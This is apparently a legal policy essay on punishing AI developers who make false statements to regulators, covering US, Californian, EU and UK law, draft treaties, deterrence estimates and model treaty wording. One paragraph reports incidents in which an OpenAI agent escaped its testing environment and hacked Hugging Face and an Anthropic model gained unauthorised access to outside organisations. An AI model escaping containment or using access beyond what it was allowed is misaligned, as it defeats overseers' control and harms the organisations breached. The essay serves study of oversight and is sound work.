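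If an engineer knowingly and falsely tells the Commerce Department's AI evaluation centre that the version it is testing has the same safeguards as the public one, Section 1001 would probably apply. A defence lawyer could argue that the centre has no real authority over a model because it cannot block its release, citing the Supreme Court's 1984 test of whether an agency has power to act in the situation. The prosecutor would reply that the lie could affect the centre's official decisions, such as what to test and what to tell other agencies. The prosecutor's argument is stronger, but a statute giving the centre express power to evaluate models would settle the question.

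A company that publishes a safety report only on its own website has made no statement to an agency, and a false sentence in the report is unlikely to become a crime just because an official later reads it. It could become one if an agency asks about the model and the company sends the report as its answer. SB 53 already covers the online version, but the most a developer operating in California risks under it is a civil penalty.

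Other federal laws cover some public lies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive consumers, and prosecutors can charge people who lie to get money from customers or investors with wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison. Both laws are harder to apply to a company that understates a danger to avoid regulation, without trying to get money or property.

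Section 1001 also gives state regulators little protection against false statements. A false report to California's Office of Emergency Services is a state matter. SB 53 lets the office send incident reports to the federal government, and a prosecutor could argue that this made the lie part of a federal matter, but few would want to rely on that argument.

### Bills in Congress

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September 2026. According to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026), the bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. If a court counted each day a false statement went uncorrected as a new violation, a company could face a penalty of up to $91 million after a year, compared with $1 million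 under SB 53. A court might equally decide that the company made the false statement only once. Drafters could avoid this dispute by requiring companies to correct errors by a deadline and applying the daily penalty from then on.

An earlier proposal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit their models to an Energy Department testing programme. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. Developers that deploy a model without complying would face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

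These bills would strengthen the law on lying even without a clause on false statements, because developers would have to report to a federal agency with authority over them, and section 1001 would clearly apply to those reports. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord on AI safety. Its four voluntary steps include "robust internal controls", an "independent external auditor" and a board committee to read the auditors' reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

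The Trump administration's AI task force plan attaches no penalty to a misstatement. Under deadlines the task force set on 3 December, each company is supposed to have an internal safety team and an outside auditor by the end of the year. A story quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) calls the plan "nonbinding", and Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, notes that companies face no penalty for missing the deadlines.

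A company that lied directly to the task force could still face a charge under section 1001, because the task force is part of the federal government. But a company is more likely to lie to the auditor, a private firm that it pays. That lie is not a false statement to the government unless the company expects the auditor to pass the information on. Federal securities rules already forbid directors and officers of listed companies to mislead the accountants who audit their financial statements. The accord says that its steps may later become law, and Congress could then extend this rule to cover lies to safety auditors.

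The table applies the rules to the developer that used 1.4 × 10^26 operations and reported 9 × 10^25.

| Rule | Does it punish the false figure? | Maximum penalty | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Doubtful, but it penalises the missing safety reports | $1 million per violation | Civil, large developers only |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Depends on whether the figure is in a document the Act requires | $1 million, then $3 million | Civil |
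| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Yes, if the Commission asked for the figure | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Administrative, company only |
| Section 1001 | Yes, if the developer told a federal agency and the speaker knew it was false | 5 years in prison; fines of $250,000 for a person or $500,000 for a company | Criminal |
| White House accord | No | None | None |

### Which lies a prosecutor could prove

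Some of the claims developers make are much easier to disprove than others. Computing power is the closest equivalent to tonnes of thiodiglycol. If a developer ran 50,000 chips for 80 days at an average of 40% of their top speed of 10^15 operations a second, the training run used about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. Invoices and electricity bills would show roughly how many chips ran and for how long. They would not show the 40%, so a developer could falsely claim 26% and report only 9 × 10^25 operations. Investigators would need the logs that record how fast the chips were working. These are ordinary business records, and many employees would know if someone had altered them.

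Developers could honestly disagree about whether some computing power counts under SB 53. The law includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after its main training. It does not specifically mention computing power used to generate artificial training data, so a developer that left this out could plausibly say it had misread the law.

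Test results are nearly as easy to check. A developer usually keeps each question, the model's answer and the score, and someone else can rerun the test if the developer has saved the version of the model it tested. Scores vary a little by chance, so a small difference doesn't prove a misstatement, but a reported score of 10% would be hard to explain if the logged score was 60%.

A developer can mislead a regulator with less legal risk by reporting selectively than by lying. It might test its model for dangerous knowledge ten times, with different instructions each time, and publish only the lowest score. That score would be true, so a law that covers only false statements would miss this, as the US Supreme Court's decision in the Chicago loan case suggests. The Californian and European rules both cover misleading statements as well. It is harder still to prove anything against a developer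 that made little effort to draw out what its model could do, because its low score is accurate and it can say that it tested as well as it knew how.

Whether a prosecutor can prove that a security claim was false depends on its wording. "Two employees must approve every copy of the model's weights" (the numbers that make up a trained model) is either true or false on a given day, and the access logs and the history of the system's settings would show which. If the company says only that its security is strong, or that it has the "robust internal controls" of the White House accord, a prosecutor has almost nothing to disprove. Regulators who want honest answers should ask about specific measures on a specific date.

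Forecasts of risk are the hardest statements to prove dishonest. A company that estimates a very low chance of catastrophe may be badly wrong without lying, and even a catastrophe would not prove that it lied. A prosecutor would need evidence that the writers did not believe the estimate, such as an internal message giving a much higher figure. In a 2015 case about statements to investors, the US Supreme Court held that an opinion can also mislead if the speaker omits important facts about how they formed it. That rule comes from securities law, but it would suit risk reports well, because investigators can check whether a company ran the analysis it implies it ran.

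### When an evaluator disagrees with a risk report

Risk reports also contain judgements that outsiders may dispute without anyone having lied. For example, a developer might publish a report saying that AI has sped up its research only slightly. A few months later, an independent evaluator that has seen the company's internal data might conclude that the report understated the acceleration.

This would be a serious criticism, but not an accusation of lying. The rate of progress depends on which tasks the evaluators choose and how they measure improvement, and deciding how much of the change is due to AI takes further judgement. The evaluator's later estimate also does not show what the report's writers believed when they published it. Under SB 53, the developer could argue that its statement was reasonable and made in good faith, and the Attorney General would need more than the evaluator's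 disagreement to defeat that argument.

The position would be different if the report had given a measured figure while the company's records showed a much higher measurement, or if the writers had known of contrary results and implied that none existed.

The public may be unable to judge such a dispute, because the developer can withhold some of the evidence. SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires, for reasons such as protecting trade secrets, but they must keep the unredacted information for five years. Investigators who suspected a lie could therefore still obtain that information.

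### Complaints and investigations so far

No regulator appears to have publicly accused a frontier developer of lying to it. American regulators have acted against smaller companies for false claims about AI, but those cases concerned what the companies told customers and investors. In 2024 the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a total of $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled with Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although the FTC said independent testing had found 53%. The final order requires the company to have evidence for any such claims in the future. The Workado case was fairly simple because anyone could test the product, which is seldom possible with an unreleased model.

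The best-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required for models with a high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI had failed to follow its framework, and a statement that it had followed it would have been false. Because the dispute was about the meaning of OpenAI's own document, the company's reading might be reasonable even if a court preferred another. No public enforcement action seems to have followed.

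It is too early to expect many cases. The California offices that receive incident reports and employee complaints do not have to publish their first annual summaries until 2027, and those will be anonymized. SB 53 protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, but it offers them no reward like those American courts give ship engineers.

Europe's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such companies. Mills gives the date as 1 September and says that more than 30 companies received a request. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers.

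The AI Office has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about two incidents that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the reporting, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office asked for more after finding the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient, but it has not alleged that those documents were false.

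The inquiry is open, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. If the Act does not cover them, the companies could challenge the requests. If it does, either company could be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover for a misleading answer, even if the incident itself broke no rule.

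## Designing criminal liability for declarations to an international AI body

No international body yet receives declarations from AI developers, so rules for punishing a false one exist only as proposals. These proposals cover bans on dangerous AI much more thoroughly than they cover companies that lie about what they are training.

### What the published drafts do about lying

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's SB 53. States would have to report any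 run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations to a Coalition Technical Body before it starts, estimate how many operations it will use, and give access to the code and data.

Article IX of the draft requires each state to impose penalties that deter "restricted research", such as work on much more efficient training methods, and to pass any laws it needs for this. This penal clause does not cover false reports. "Falsification of declarations" appears only in Article X, which protects whistleblowers from retaliation when they report it or other listed violations. A state would therefore have to protect an engineer who exposed a false figure, but would have no express duty to punish the executive who filed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same gap.

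The draft's other remedies apply to states and would not punish the person who wrote a false figure in a declaration. Its Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make a state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "protective actions", which can include military strikes on data centres.

The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* comes closer. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it for the UK, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament in September 2026. Clause 19 of the published draft provides up to two years in prison for giving false or misleading information with the intention of concealing something relevant to the Act, but it covers only information given under clauses 12 and 13. Clause 12 requires returns from companies that supply computing power. Clause 13 is about safety precautions for developers and does not itself require them to report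 anything. The offence would clearly cover a cloud company that misstated who had rented its chips, but it would cover a developer that misstated a training run only if ministers created a reporting duty by regulation.

The bill would also require the government to seek a treaty, but clause 19 does not mention lies to an international body. This omission may never matter, because the bill may not become law. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills introduced by individual members very rarely do, and Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support this one.

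In the United States, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate or circumvent the bill's bans, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. Their summary of the bill does not mention false statements, though a court might treat declaring a false figure as circumventing a ban. They had not released the full text when they announced the bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

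An offence of lying is useful even if building superintelligence already carries very severe penalties. Under the British bill, a prosecutor would have to convince a jury that someone was developing a system able to neutralise the armed forces or the government, or was recklessly disregarding that risk. Proving that a company used 3 × 10^26 operations and reported 9 × 10^25 would be much easier. American prosecutors already take this approach with ship engineers, charging them over false record books when they cannot charge them for dumping.

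### Where the developer files

The designers of an AI body first have to decide whether developers report to a National Authority or directly to the body. The draft treaty requires states to report to the body, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Developers then report to their own government, so the ordinary laws against deceiving officials still apply. Direct filing is faster, though, which matters if reports are due before a training run begins.

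A treaty could have both advantages if developers sent the same form to national officials and the international body at the same time. A false figure would then be a lie to national officials, so a law such as section 1001 would clearly apply, and the body would see exactly what the company wrote. Governments will object that a form might reveal military work. The form could be limited to numbers, dates and places, while the code and data stayed at the developer's site, where inspectors could read them. The draft treaty also bars inspectors from removing data from the training facility. A government that insisted on withholding an entry should have to send the body the form with that entry visibly blank.

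A threshold also gives a developer a reason to file nothing, which a law against false declarations would not punish. Every company with enough chips to cross the threshold should therefore declare its largest run each year, however small. At the average chip speed used earlier, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a company with 7,500 chips would need 386 days to reach 10^26 operations, so the annual duty could start at about that size. Chips are getting faster, so the duty should be based on computing capacity rather than the number of chips.

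### Naming the offence and setting the sentence

An assimilation clause, which makes a state treat a lie to the body like a lie to its own officials, would be a poor choice on its own for AI. SB 53, the most obvious domestic comparison in California, sets a civil penalty for false statements, and a government could copy that and still comply with the clause. The treaty should name the offence and require states to make it a crime. Negotiators usually resist this because so many legislatures have to agree, but the legislatures that matter most for AI are few.

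National law can still settle the details, including sentencing. A treaty that set a minimum sentence would raise constitutional problems in some countries and force judges to imprison minor offenders. It would be better for the treaty to require a maximum sentence of at least a certain length. A 2017 EU directive on fraud against the EU budget does this by requiring a maximum of at least four years in prison for serious cases, and judges can still impose much less. A four-year maximum would also comfortably exceed the threshold in many extradition treaties, which cover only offences with a maximum sentence of at least one year.

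For companies, the floor for fines should be a percentage of worldwide turnover, because a fixed sum that would ruin a start-up may be negligible for one of the largest technology companies.

### Reading the law before accepting applications

The OPCW admits members before asking about their laws, and dozens still have incomplete ones. An AI body may be able to check a country's law first if it has something to withhold, such as approvals. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international agency that grants approvals, and under the draft treaty no monitored run can start without inspectors' written consent. The body could refuse to process applications from a country until its lawyers had checked that the country's offence covers statements to the body itself, applies to individuals as well as companies, and can be prosecuted by an identifiable authority.

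Developers would then have a commercial reason to lobby their own legislature for the law, even though it might put their executives in prison. The review would be cheap, since a few lawyers could read every relevant statute each year, and it would replace self-reported checkboxes with a reading of the statutes themselves.

It would fail against a government that did not want its developers to apply. It would also be hard to use against the United States or China, because either might soon leave a body that turned away applications from its developers. A new treaty would also need a grace period, perhaps a year in which the body accepts applications provisionally. The treaty should set the end date, or the provisional arrangement will probably become permanent.

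### After a referral

Under the draft treaty's procedure for suspected violations, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. These short deadlines suit an emergency, but the complaint also warns the government, and probably the developer, before anyone has secured evidence such as training logs, which can be deleted in minutes.

The treaty should therefore require a government to order the developer to preserve its records before asking it for an explanation. Under the British bill, a minister can do this with a "preservation notice", which forbids a company to delete or alter specified data. Once the records are preserved, the referral rules suggested for chemical cases, which set a deadline and require reasons for declining, would suit AI cases too. If the company is based in one country and the chips are in another, the body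 should send the file to both countries.

Inspections deserve as much care, because they produce much of the evidence. Under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the chemical treaty, an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to stop it. The draft treaty partly compensates by letting both powers run their own verification, with access to everything the technical body receives. That might satisfy the two governments, but everyone else would depend on what the two chose to reveal.

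### Could the body manage without a crime?

Some proposals for an AI body rely on pressure other than criminal liability. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries rather than companies. It would check whether each country's regulation met international standards, and other states could ban imports of goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* explains that the model comes from aviation, shipping and the FATF.

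The advantage is that the body would not need to learn any company's secrets or decide whether 9 × 10^25 was the true figure. National regulators, who can search offices and compel witnesses, would do that. A country's exports would depend on how well they did it, so its government could not easily ignore the standards. The FATF's lists suggest that this kind of pressure can change laws. But a ban would punish exporters who had done nothing wrong, so other states would be slow to impose one on a large trading partner. Auditors might also certify a country for generally good regulation while its government was helping a favoured developer hide a training run.

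Certification can be combined with a criminal offence. The organisation could make a national offence of false declaration one of the conditions for a certificate. This would amount to the legal review described above, backed by trade restrictions.

Others would rather fine companies or stop them from training. Fines need less proof than convictions, and it seems right that the company should pay, since it gets most of the benefit of the lie. Losing permission to train could hurt more than a fine, because a developer delayed by six months can lose its lead. The British bill would let a minister suspend a company's work without waiting for a trial if the minister reasonably believes that the company is breaking the rules and that the work could contribute to superintelligence.

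However, a country can revoke a licence only if it requires one. In the United States, Executive Order 14409 set up voluntary government access to models before release. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that nothing in the order's section on this access authorises mandatory licensing of new models. This limit applies only to that section, but Congress would probably have to create a licence before a regulator could revoke one.

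Fines on companies can work well alongside prosecutions of individuals, if governments are careful about which comes first. Many legal systems restrict punishing the same person twice for the same conduct, so a quick administrative fine on a manager could prevent a later trial. Regulators should fine the company for careless errors and leave cases against individuals to prosecutors.

The most ambitious alternative is to measure what the chips do and rely less on declarations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance. Three are technical: security features inside chips, taps on the data passing between them, and sensors that record signals such as power use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Once fully developed, each could verify compliance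 without the others.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how declarations could be verified through "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of every job its chips have done. To check the register, verifiers rerun a sample of the jobs on computers that both sides trust. They then add up the unexplained chip time and assess whether it would be enough for a forbidden run.

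This method still starts from a declaration, because the operator writes the register. Measurement makes a false entry easier to find and gives a prosecutor evidence that does not depend on a witness's memory, but it may leave a margin of error. If power readings could establish a run's size only to within 25%, they would not prove that a declared 9 × 10^25 was really 1.1 × 10^26, though they would easily rule out 3 × 10^26.

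Most of the verification technology is not ready either. Scher and Thiergart expect the vast majority of their approaches to need years of research, and Baker and colleagues think determined states could probably get round the chip-based and sensor-based methods until there is substantial progress. The methods available soonest depend on employees' willingness to talk, which the law strongly influences.

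### Few host countries, but training can move

Chemical plants relevant to the OPCW could be in almost any country, so it needs laws in nearly all of them. Scher and colleagues describe the United States and China as the centres of most frontier AI development. Good statutes in those two countries would cover most of the developers relevant to an AI body, and a treaty could start operating with a dozen members. Small states' slow progress towards complete chemical laws is therefore less discouraging for an AI treaty than it looks.

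A developer could move a training run abroad in little more than a weekend, much faster than a company could move a thiodiglycol plant, by renting chips in another country and controlling them from its own office. Countries with large data centres therefore also need an offence of making false declarations, even if they have no developers of their own.

It should be possible to draw up that list. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find data centres with as few as about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 10,000 chips would need 289 days to reach 10^26 operations, so a site small enough to stay hidden would take most of a year to cross the threshold. A developer could shorten the time by splitting the run among many small sites, which Scher and Thiergart regard as a significant problem for verification.

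The law can also make the offence depend on who makes the declaration, so that a developer cannot avoid liability by moving its chips abroad. The British bill is weaker here because it does not cover activities carried out wholly outside the UK. If staff in London organised a substantial part of a run in a rented data centre abroad, a prosecutor could argue that the run was carried out partly in the UK, but a developer could prevent this by moving those staff too.

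The harder problem is a government that wants a training run hidden. Syria's government, for example, lied about its own weapons. Even a democracy with independent courts might not want its rivals to know how far ahead its leading AI company was, especially if its armed forces used the model. No wording of the law can make that government's prosecutors take the case. The international body would have to depend on rival states' intelligence services, which would have good reason to look for the lie but might not be willing to reveal their sources in court. The accused government could also dismiss their evidence as propaganda. A crime of false declaration is therefore useful mainly when the developer has deceived its own government as well.

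### One false figure in three countries

Suppose a treaty requires developers to report any training run above 10^26 operations before it starts, and to declare their largest run at the end of each year. A developer trains a model on 100,000 chips for 87 days, which comes to 3 × 10^26 operations at the speeds assumed above. It files no report beforehand, and at the end of the year it declares that its largest run used 9 × 10^25 operations.

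The data centre's power records show that the chips were under heavy load for 87 days, but the declared run would have taken only 26. The developer says it used the other 61 days for small experiments. The body asks for the job logs and reruns a sample of the supposed experiments, which do not produce the recorded results. Then an engineer tells the body that all 87 days were one run.

In the first country, it is a crime to knowingly or recklessly give false information to the National Authority or the body. Prosecutors can charge the company and whoever supplied the figure. They can prove the true number from the logs, and messages about "staying under 26" would help them prove knowledge. The falsehood matters because it kept the run out of review. The best defence is probably an honest mistake about which operations count. If two thirds of the operations were used for reinforcement learning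 after the main training, an executive might say he thought the rules excluded that work. That defence would be hard to sustain if the form had told him to include it.

The second country punishes only failure to report. This works better here than it would for the English chemical plant, whose manager did send in a report. The developer committed the offence by not reporting a run of 3 × 10^26 in advance, and the prosecutor may not need to prove that anyone lied. But the court would be punishing only the failure to report, perhaps with a modest fine. If the developer had instead reported the run on time as 1.1 × 10^26, a prosecutor might have no case, because the required report was filed, even though the lie could have led to a much lighter review.

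The third country has no law against lying to the body. A general offence of lying to officials might still apply if the developer sent its declaration through a government office, but if it sent the figure only to the body, prosecutors may have no offence to charge. The legislature can pass a law afterwards, but human rights law does not allow a conviction for something that was not a crime at the time. The body can then only complain and use whatever measures the treaty allows against the state.

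If the developer in the third country is a subsidiary of a company from the first, the parent company could be prosecuted at home for supplying the false figure, provided that the offence there covers declarations the country's companies make anywhere. One strict law in the country where most developers are based could therefore do more than mild laws in twenty countries that only host their chips.

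### How large the penalty has to be

Deterrence depends on how much a liar gains and how likely the liar is to be punished. Suppose a developer gains $200 million by lying to avoid review, perhaps because it can release a model two months early, and has a 10% chance of being caught and fined. On average, a fine then costs the developer a tenth of its face value, so the fine must exceed $2 billion ($200 million divided by 0.1) to outweigh the gain.

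With a cap of $1 million, as in SB 53, lying costs a company $100,000 on average and gains it 2,000 times as much. A company that considered only money would treat the penalty as a small fee.

Confiscating the profit only slightly reduces the fine needed to deter a lie. If the authorities take back the $200 million whenever they catch the lie, the developer still keeps it nine times out of ten, so the additional fine must exceed $1.8 billion.

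The table shows the fine needed at different chances of punishment, if the company keeps its gain. The last two columns show how large a company's turnover must be for a percentage cap to allow such a fine. The EU's AI Act sets the cap at 3%, and the British bill sets it at 10% for building superintelligence, with a minimum cap of £18 million.

| Chance of punishment | Fine needed | Turnover needed with a 3% cap | Turnover needed with a 10% cap |
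|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $8 billion | $267 billion | $80 billion |
| 10% | $2 billion | $67 billion | $20 billion |
| 25% | $800 million | $27 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% | $400 million | $13 billion | $4 billion |

The top row is realistic if investigators detect a tenth of the lies and prosecutors act on a quarter of the cases they receive. In that case, even a 10% cap would deter only the largest companies. A developer with little revenue could not pay $2 billion, and no fine could do more than bankrupt it.

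The threat of prison can deter the people who write a false figure because they get only part of the gain, and because their company cannot take the punishment for them as it can by reimbursing a fine. If the lie added $200 million to the company's value, an executive with 5% of the shares might be $10 million richer, while an engineer who altered the logs might gain nothing beyond keeping her job. A 10% chance of a two-year sentence is equivalent, on average, to 73 days in prison. Some executives would risk that for $10 million, but few engineers would do so to keep a salary.

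Falsifying a large figure also takes accomplices. Suppose that each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of reporting it in a year, independently of the others. If five people know, the chance that at least one reports it is about 10%. If 20 know, it is 33%, and the fine needed falls from $2 billion to about $600 million. If protection and rewards raised each person's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance that at least one of the 20 reports it would be 64%, and the fine needed would be a little over $300 million.

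These calculations are optimistic, because a dishonest executive will choose accomplices who are unlikely to talk. Baker and colleagues similarly argue that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. Scher and colleagues worry that rewarding informants across borders could look like paying citizens to betray their own countries, and their draft offers protection and asylum instead.

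The threat of prison can also discourage reporting, because an engineer who has already altered a log has a reason to keep quiet. The law should therefore promise immunity, or at least a much lighter sentence, to the first participant who comes forward before an investigation starts.

Better detection would probably deter false declarations more than longer sentences would. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the research found much more consistent evidence that the likelihood of being caught deters crime than that severe punishment does. Most of that research is about ordinary crime, and executives with lawyers may weigh risks more carefully than burglars do. But doubling a sentence from five years to ten won't deter false declarations if nobody checks the logs.

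### Model wording

The following clauses are illustrations, and the figures in square brackets are for negotiators or legislators to choose. The treaty clause could read:

> 1. Each Party shall make it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give false or misleading information in a declaration under this Agreement or in reply to a question from the Body.
> 2. The maximum sentence for an individual shall be at least [four] years in prison. The maximum fine for a company shall be at least [10]% of its worldwide annual turnover. A Party whose law does not recognise corporate crime may impose the fine by administrative decision.
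> 3. Each Party shall apply this offence to acts on its territory, and to acts anywhere by its nationals and by companies established on its territory.
> 4. A Party that receives a referral shall order the preservation of relevant records within [two] days and submit the case to its prosecutors. Within [six] months it shall tell the Body whether the prosecutors have opened an investigation and, if not, why.

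The national offence needs more detail:

> 1. A person commits an offence by giving the National Authority or the Body information that is false or misleading in a material particular, if the person knows that it is, or is aware of a serious risk that it is and unreasonably takes that risk.
> 2. This section applies to information about the operations used in a training run, the chips that carried it out, the result of a required test, or whether a specified safeguard was working on a specified date.
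> 3. It also applies to a person who gives such information to someone else, aware that it is likely to reach the National Authority or the Body.
> 4. Information is misleading if it leaves out a fact that the person knows and that is needed to make the rest accurate. It is material if it could influence a decision by the National Authority or the Body.
> 5. A figure is not false if the person calculated it correctly under the published counting rules.
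> 6. A person who reports an incident within [72] hours of discovering it commits an offence in that first report only if they knowingly give false information in it.
> 7. A person who corrects an error within [30] days of discovering it, and before learning of any inspection or investigation, is not liable for the original statement. Knowingly failing to correct it in that time is an offence.

Under this wording, the developer that declared 9 × 10^25 would be guilty if it knew the figure was false, wherever its chips were. So would a developer that reported a run of 3 × 10^26 as 1.1 × 10^26, a case the failure-to-report rule did not cover. A developer that ran a required test ten times and reported only the lowest score would probably be guilty of misleading by omission. The offence would also apply to an engineer who altered the logs and passed the wrong total to an honest colleague.

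### Is the offence too vague?

American courts strike down criminal laws that do not give ordinary people fair notice of what they prohibit, and many other countries have a similar principle. An offence defined by numbers should meet this standard more easily than one defined by "superintelligence", but numbers can be ambiguous too.

The draft treaty counts either the operations a run actually performs or their equivalent at 16-bit precision, whichever is higher. Precision is the number of binary digits a chip uses for each number. Suppose a developer performs 9 × 10^25 operations at 32-bit precision. If each counts as two 16-bit operations, the official total is 1.8 × 10^26. The developer could honestly report either total, but they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. The draft also leaves it unclear whether producing artificial training data counts. The declaration form must therefore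 state the counting rules, and a developer that follows them must be safe from prosecution.

Thresholds can also change quickly. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower one immediately, for up to 30 days, if delay would be dangerous. The model offence would still work fairly well, because a false figure is false whatever the threshold. But a change could make an unimportant error material, so courts should judge materiality by the threshold the government had published when the person made the statement.

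### Will people stop being candid?

A more serious objection is that fear of prosecution would make developers tell the body less. The same worry arises with chemical plants, but an AI body needs early, uncertain warnings much more than the OPCW does, because a model's behaviour is harder to predict than a chemical's.

The model offence reduces this risk by leaving out opinions and forecasts. A company that wrongly estimates the chance of a catastrophe commits no crime, so some dishonest reassurance would also go unpunished. The rule for first incident reports lets an engineer send a rough account the same day without checking every detail. The British bill takes a similar approach with an accident-reporting regime, though ministers would have to write most of it.

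Another part of the British bill would do the opposite. It treats anyone who is "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence as having committed it. To avoid liability, the accused must prove that they had no intent, had no reasonable way to know, and took all reasonable steps to avoid involvement. An engineer who passed accurate data to a dishonest executive could have to prove all of this, so staff in that position would have good reason to avoid working on declarations. The prosecution should have to prove what each individual knew.

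Companies would still be somewhat less candid, and they would certainly spend more on lawyers. These drawbacks seem acceptable for facts that a company can check, such as which chips ran and for how long, but they would be much harder to justify for a general duty to be truthful about risk.

### Could governments choose whom to prosecute?

A government could use the offence against a developer whose politics it disliked and ignore the same error by a company it relied on. Outsiders can look for a pattern across many shipping or bribery cases. But a country with five frontier developers might have one prosecution in ten years, and nobody could tell from a single case whether the choice to prosecute was fair.

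Publishing reasons for declined referrals would help prevent favouritism. The treaty could also require governments to refer every discrepancy above a fixed size, say 20%, to an independent prosecutor. Officials would then have less chance to overlook a favoured company's error, though the prosecutor could still decline the case.

If any state could try any developer's executives, a rival power could arrest one at an airport over a disputed figure in a declaration. The model treaty clause therefore limits each state to prosecuting acts on its territory or by its own nationals and companies. Under this limit, some liars will escape prosecution when their home governments protect them. Wider jurisdiction would catch a few of them, but it would also make executives worry about which countries they could visit and make their governments much less likely to join the treaty.
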